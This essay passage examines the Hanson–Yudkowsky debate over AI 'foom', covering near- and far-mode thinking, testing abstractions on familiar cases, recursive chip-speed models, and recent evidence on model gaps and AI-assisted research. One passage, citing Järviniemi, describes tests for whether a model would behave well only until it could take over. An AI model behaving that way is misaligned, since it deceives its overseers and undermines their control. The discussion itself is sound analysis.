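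Far mode should also make people too calm. In "The Future Seems Shiny" Hanson says that distant events arouse weaker emotions, so that even human extinction "may seem no big deal". Someone in far mode would therefore be too ready to expect a robot war and not upset enough by the prospect. A person can make both errors, since one is about belief and the other about feeling, but they have opposite effects on how much the person worries. Someone who halved their estimate of the chance of war and doubled how much they cared about it would be about as worried as before. We can't tell from the theory which correction should be larger.

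*AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, which Hanson posted shortly before the Quillette essay, makes the problem worse. He says that in four decades among futurists and their audiences, he has seen most people stay vaguely optimistic until someone describes the future in plausible detail, then become deeply uncomfortable. Believing that it is all science fiction usually reassures them, but language models have made that harder to believe. If detailed thinking is the better guide to decisions, the alarm people feel when the future is described in detail deserves more weight.

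Hanson replies that most people have always feared change, and would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. He says that the public had an unusually vivid picture of a nuclear-powered future fifty years ago and in effect voted against it. If he is right, vivid, detailed thinking has its own bias against change, which moving from far mode to near mode won't remove. Hanson doesn't reconcile this with his earlier warnings about far mode.

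People can also worry about AI takeover in near mode. In *Near-mode thinking on AI*, Järviniemi (2024) contrasts repeating the classic arguments about AI risk with designing the exact tests to run on GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. The tests would show whether the model was capable enough for people to worry that it would behave well only until it could take over. Järviniemi describes a large shift from far-mode to near-mode thinking after starting to work on problems like this.

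### Labels chosen after the fact

Another difficulty is that the theory can seem to fit almost any forecast. In "The Future Seems Shiny" Hanson says that people expect trends within the future to continue with few deviations, but also that they readily believe theories that today's trends will end. For example, natural resource prices rarely rise, yet people accept that resources will soon run out and become very expensive. So a forecaster could be in far mode whether they expect economic growth to continue steadily through the age of AI or expect AI to break the trend.

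Hanson's wording suggests a way to reconcile the two. Perhaps people trust a theory more than the existing trend, and then expect the future to follow the theory smoothly. But then the sign of far mode would be overconfidence in a theory, which we can't recognise without first deciding how much confidence the theory deserves.

In January 2010 a reader called Psychohistorian made a similar complaint on LessWrong, under a post by botogol (2010), *Far & Near / Runaway Trolleys / The Proximity Of (Fat) Strangers*. botogol had been at a talk about whether it is right to push a fat man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. A fat man was sitting in the next seat, and botogol found it harder to risk hurting his feelings than to talk about sacrificing one life for five. Psychohistorian thought botogol had changed what counted as near and far to suit this reaction. Psychohistorian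 said people generally notice two opinions about something and then label one near and the other far. A proper test would state in advance what each mode predicts.

Hanson replied by asking whether Psychohistorian was really going to call a concept from dozens of academic papers meaningless because it was hard to apply in one context. Psychohistorian answered that having a major limitation is not the same as being meaningless, and that phrenology had plenty of papers too.

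Hanson's reply missed the point. In the experiments, researchers choose the near and distant groups in advance, so they can't adjust the labels to fit the results. Nobody fixes the labels in advance when Hanson attributes a forecast about AI to far mode. His diagnosis of a particular forecaster could therefore be arbitrary even if all the papers are correct.

Hanson's own explanation of disagreement shows how easily the labels "near" and "far" can be reassigned. In January 2009 he wrote that we disagree because we see the detailed reasons for our own opinions but explain other people's by broad traits, such as their interests or education. In July 2010 he cited four studies that suggested a different view. People who thought about an issue concretely took a stranger's opinion into account, while people who thought about it abstractly stuck more closely to their existing values. On this view,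 other people's opinions are among the details that far mode leaves out. Hanson was right to change his mind in response to evidence. But he had used the same two modes to explain the same stubbornness in two different ways, so the stubbornness alone could not have counted against either explanation.

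## Testing ideas about AI on familiar cases

In "Test Near, Apply Far", posted on 3 December 2008 in the middle of the foom debate, Hanson argued that for distant subjects we should rely on ideas that have already worked on familiar ones. New theories and concepts are very easy to invent, he wrote, so we have to find out which are useful, and that is easiest where we already know a lot. He called far "just the wrong place to try new things." His remedy avoids the problem of labels, because it judges an idea without asking whether its author was thinking in near or far mode.

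Companies often asked Hanson whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, and that anyone with doubts should test them on topics where many similar forecasts can be made in a short time and compared with those from rival methods. Likewise, someone who proposes a new kind of matter to explain the huge voids in the distant universe should ask where to find or make some of it nearby.

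Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to forecast it decently. This concession matters because advanced AI may be a change of the same kind. But allowing untested ideas wouldn't have helped those observers much. They could have invented a theory that predicted humans, but also a thousand that predicted things that never happened, with no way to choose among them.

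### Five tests

In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that people don't test their abstractions. He thinks educated people trust abstractions too much because they gain more status by understanding and repeating them than by noticing when they fail. Academics at least challenge each other's abstractions. Hanson enjoys the company of "rationalists", the community that grew up around blogs like Yudkowsky's, but thinks such groups are unusually fond of abstraction and test it less.

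Hanson suggests five kinds of test and adds that there is no general recipe. The questions on the right of the table, which are not his, apply these tests to the idea that an AI will improve itself faster and faster.

| Hanson's test | A question it raises about self-improving AI |
|---|---|
| Find examples and see which abstract claims hold for them | Programmers use compilers to write better compilers. Has that made compilers improve faster and faster? |
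| Look for patterns in examples and see which abstractions fit | Of the technologies that help to improve themselves, how many sped up for long? |
| Check any symmetry that the abstraction implies | If a theory treats twice as many researchers and twice as fast researchers as equivalent, do they achieve the same? |
| Where one abstraction includes another, apply both | Do we get the same forecast if we treat self-improvement as a case of economic growth? |
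| Compare related abstractions | Do computing power, intelligence and research output rise together where we can measure all three? |

Hanson also suggests listening to "aged" polymaths, who have collected tests and examples from many fields. A commenter replied that such people ran medicine before the 20th century and physics before the 17th, and got almost everything wrong. They lacked experiments and proofs that could correct them regardless of which ideas were in fashion. The same objection applies to ideas that Hanson trusts because many economists have worked on them. That work is a good reason for trust only if the economists' data could have shown the ideas to be wrong.

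### More detail is not a test

Each detail added to a story about the future makes the story less likely to be true, even if it makes it easier to believe. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of about 11%. So although near mode is detailed, the remedy is not to imagine the future more vividly.

Hanson gave a different reason for distrusting vivid pictures in *Beware Detached Detail*, posted the day after *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs*. If others judge our sincerity by our concrete thoughts, we gain by having vivid thoughts that look good and require no sacrifice. A film can persuade you that you would have fought the Nazis, yet not change how you treat your neighbours. Hanson calls the details in such vivid thoughts "detached". The details you notice when you look for traffic before crossing a street are attached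 to your experience and to a decision. By this standard, an hour-by-hour story of an AI takeover could be as much a product of far mode as a slogan about one.

The distinction also helps to reconcile the remedy with a July 2007 post by Hanson, reprinted in *Our Thinking*. In it he warned against the "inside view", forecasting from the details of the case at hand, and recommended the "outside view", forecasting from the record of similar cases. He had spent the 4th of July on a 1,500-piece jigsaw. Several times he felt sure he had tried every possible place for a piece, and was tempted to conclude that the box was missing many pieces or held extras from another puzzle. He overruled the feeling because that many missing or extra pieces seemed unlikely, and in the end one piece was missing and none were extra.

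Hanson's 2007 warning against relying on details is consistent with his 2008 warning against neglecting them if what matters is whether a forecast draws on cases whose outcome we know. The details of the jigsaw all came from one unfinished puzzle, but he knew from finished puzzles that boxes rarely contain many wrong pieces. Hanson suspected that people who forecast schedules by imagining the details of a project do badly because most of those details are detached from known cases.

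Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, whose 1993 paper on forecasting Hanson quoted, wrote that the outside view works well for common events but will fail to predict extreme and exceptional ones. Forecasters who use it must also decide which cases are similar.

### Which cases count as similar

Hanson compared advanced AI to the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and called them all "singularities", meaning sudden increases in growth rates. In November 2008, Yudkowsky argued in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that using one word for such different things comes close to assuming the conclusion.

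He described two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to know that it has killed other humans. The other is to know enough chemistry to see that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will stop his nerves from working his muscles, even if you have never seen that happen. Reasoning from causes can therefore cover a case without precedent. Yudkowsky added that we already rely on ideas about causes when we decide which things to group together. Hanson answered that his own grouping came from growth economics, whose ideas thousands of researchers had tested for decades on systems "like" a self-improving AI.

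The day after "Test Near, Apply Far", Yudkowsky replied in "Underconstrained Abstractions" that past data usually fit more than one idea. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could describe progress per year, progress per dollar of investment (with diminishing returns), or progress per unit of thought by human researchers. All three can fit the past because time, money and thought accumulated together, but they give different forecasts once researchers can think faster.

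Hanson wanted ideas that specialists had at least compared with data and with rival ideas, which he said was asking for less than proof. He thought we can't trust untested ideas "just because it would be convenient".

### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky used Moore's Law again in "Sustained Strong Recursion" to explain what he meant by recursion. In his example, chips double in speed every 18 months while researchers think at a constant speed. If the researchers are instead programs running on the latest chips, the first doubling still takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on. The times add up to 36 months, at which point the chips' speed becomes infinite.

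In suitable units, the equation is dy/dt = e^y, where y is the logarithm of chip speed. The rate at which y rises is therefore proportional to chip speed, rather than steady as it is with human researchers. If the researchers upgraded continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, the speed would become infinite even sooner, after about 26 months.

Real chips can't become infinitely fast, but Yudkowsky offered the example as an illustration. A few days earlier, in *Hard Takeoff*, he had written that a real takeoff would include too many jumps and bottlenecks for any mathematics to predict its path. Hanson replied that the example left out factors that even simple growth models include.

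Diminishing returns are one such thing. Hanson pointed out elsewhere in the debate that people tend to make the easiest improvements first. The effect on the example depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last:

| Research needed for each doubling | Months per doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 18, 9, 4.5 … | Infinite speed after 36 months |
| 1.5 times the last | 18, 13.5, 10.1 … | Infinite speed after 72 months |
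| Twice the last | 18, 18, 18 … | Steady doubling, as before |
| Three times the last | 18, 27, 40.5 … | Growth slows down |

We can't tell from a record of chip speeds which row is right. If the amount of research stayed constant while speeds doubled every 18 months, the first row is right. If research also doubled every 18 months, the third row is right, and running the researchers on their own chips would only keep up the old pace. This supports Yudkowsky's point that the data leave several possibilities open, but it also supports Hanson's method, because anyone can narrow them by finding out how much research past doublings took.

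The two also argued about whether having faster researchers is equivalent to having more of them. In 1998 Hanson had written a paper on economic growth with machine workers, and Yudkowsky complained that it left out minds faster than human ones. Hanson explained that the simplest economic models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky replied that nine women can't have a baby in one month. He argued that in software and science, a hundred times as many people achieve much less than the same people working a hundred times as long. Whoever owned chips a hundred times faster could use them to run either more minds or faster ones, so he thought the effect would be at least as great as speeding up time a hundredfold.

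Hanson accepted that a model could treat the speed of researchers separately. Yudkowsky made the stronger case in this exchange, using familiar evidence from software projects. Even so, faster thinking doesn't speed up the other parts of the work, such as a chip designer's wait for factories and experiments.

Hanson complained more broadly that models of explosive growth are easy to find. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" he imagined a company that tries many models of demand for its product and finds that about half show slow growth and half explosive growth. It then asks for a million dollars, arguing that even a 0.1% chance of billions would justify the investment. Investors are right to be sceptical, since few such ventures have made billions.

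Hanson added that feedback is common in ordinary growth. For example, better transport lets an economy specialise more, including in making better transport. Yudkowsky answered that Microsoft and Google did take off, no matter how many other companies had made silly promises. Hanson agreed that some things explode, but said that a model in which something explodes is little evidence that it will.

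### How Hanson's own forecasts turned out

Hanson's most ambitious attempt to follow his own advice is the book *The Age of Em* (2016). It assumes that people learn to copy human brains into computers before they build human-level AI in any other way, then uses standard results from economics and other fields to work out how the copies would live. For example, employers could copy their best workers at will, so competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy. In 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that this kind of scenario deserved more attention and that futurists should study scenarios roughly in proportion to their probability, with some extra weight for extreme consequences.

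Hanson's *The Age of Em* is a fair example of applying tested ideas to a distant case, but economists tested those ideas on workers who take twenty years to raise. Past data don't show whether the ideas still hold for workers that an employer can copy. The book's starting assumption, that brain emulations would arrive before other human-level AI, also looks much less likely than it did in 2016, because developers have since built very capable AI without copying brains.

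Hanson's forecasts about AI itself have done worse. In December 2016 he wrote, in *This AI boom will also bust*, that machine learning was like an innovation that improves only the largest pipes. Such an innovation can produce impressive demonstrations, but most of the value is in small pipes. He said most firms that thought they wanted advanced machine learning needed only simple statistics on clean data. He concluded that the technology couldn't remake the world economy in two decades and that "this boom must soon bust".

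Ten years later, the AI boom is far bigger, but Hanson's claim about the economy covers the two decades to 2036 and could still prove right. He said in advance that if self-driving vehicles replaced most drivers within a few decades, that would be in line with past automation, but that automating another ten jobs of that size in the same period would count against him. Automation on that scale hasn't happened yet.

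Hanson started from a familiar case, the way firms used data in 2016, but the new methods proved useful for much more than the predictions those firms were making. One reader had objected at the time that AI is "not simply a fancy way to predict things".

Hanson used a similar argument in 2019 when he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away. He told AI Impacts that innovation usually comes in many small steps. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. If AI could arrive in one sudden step, with an expected wait of 200 years, the chance of it arriving would be about 0.5% each year. If it takes many small steps, the chance of it arriving in the next few years is much lower, unless we are already close.

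He added that past experience would stop being relevant if the "regime" changed, meaning the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives involved. Something like that happened when developers found that one method, training very large networks on text, worked for many tasks that researchers had treated as separate problems. The past record was a poor guide to progress with the new method, much as Yudkowsky had warned.

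Yudkowsky's expectations also had mixed success. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" he thought it unlikely that programmers with only partial insight would push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability without the AI improving itself. He wrote that it would count against him to some degree if they did. Large language models have developed in roughly that way. But he expected that an AI able to replace a person in a demanding job, such as biology research, could learn many other jobs. General-purpose models are closer to that expectation than to the specialised AIs he thought Hanson had in mind.

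In 2019 Hanson said he would like someone to track how many American jobs machines take over, a measure of progress that is easier to check than an expert's impression. *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, written after a later debate with him, concludes that an opponent could make him worry about AI doom only by persuading him to watch a different measure or to expect machines to take most jobs sooner.

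Hanson still writes about detail and occasionally about AI. The link site Bored Reading lists his post "Details Avoid Bias" from May 2025. On 25 September 2026, he posted "Don't Other AIs" on *Overcoming Bias*, which begins with a summary he requested from the chatbot Grok of how people "other" outsiders. It was the only one of his twelve posts between 18 September and 26 October with AI in its title. Most of the others were about culture and morality.

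### Two foom claims in late 2026

Foom combines several claims, and we can compare two of them with recent evidence. Hanson didn't propose these comparisons, but they follow his advice to start with cases we can observe.

One claim is that a single project will pull far ahead of everyone else. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, compared benchmark scores in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" The best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The comparison leaves out unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger.

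Downloadable models also undermine one of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a single winner. In 2008 he observed that programmers could get ready-made raw data, but almost never the knowledge that another AI had already learned. He inferred that one AI's improvements would probably not spread to other AIs. He was testing his idea on a familiar case and described that case correctly, but developers now download trained models and build on them.

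A three-month gap doesn't rule out foom, because how much it matters depends on how fast progress is. In the chip example, a rival three months behind would be at most one doubling behind for the first 33 months. After 35 and a half months it would be three doublings behind, and the leader's chips would be eight times as fast as its own. The small gap shows only that no released model has pulled away so far.

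The other claim is that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In October, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code.

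These reports measure different things, so both can be accurate. Suppose a project's tasks must be done one after another, and AI cuts the time for 26% of the work to zero. The remaining 74% takes as long as before, so the project goes only about 1.35 times as fast. AI that still needed time and supervision would save less.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, seemed to take a different view in an interview reported by The News International in November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Progress may have sped up since the October report. Or AI may contribute much of the progress without making the total faster, which would happen if each improvement took more research than the last. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how fast the lab would have advanced without AI's help.

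Growth economists, whose ideas Hanson wanted people to use, now take the possibility of an explosion seriously. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and Our Economic Future"), compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The slow tasks that people still do limit the gains from tasks that machines do fast, so the largest effects could take decades. But if AI eventually takes over nearly all the weak links, Jones thinks growth in American income per person could rise from its historical 2% a year to more than 5%. According to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, the economist Anton Korinek warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion sooner, within three years. Both economists now work at Anthropic, though Jones finished the paper before joining.
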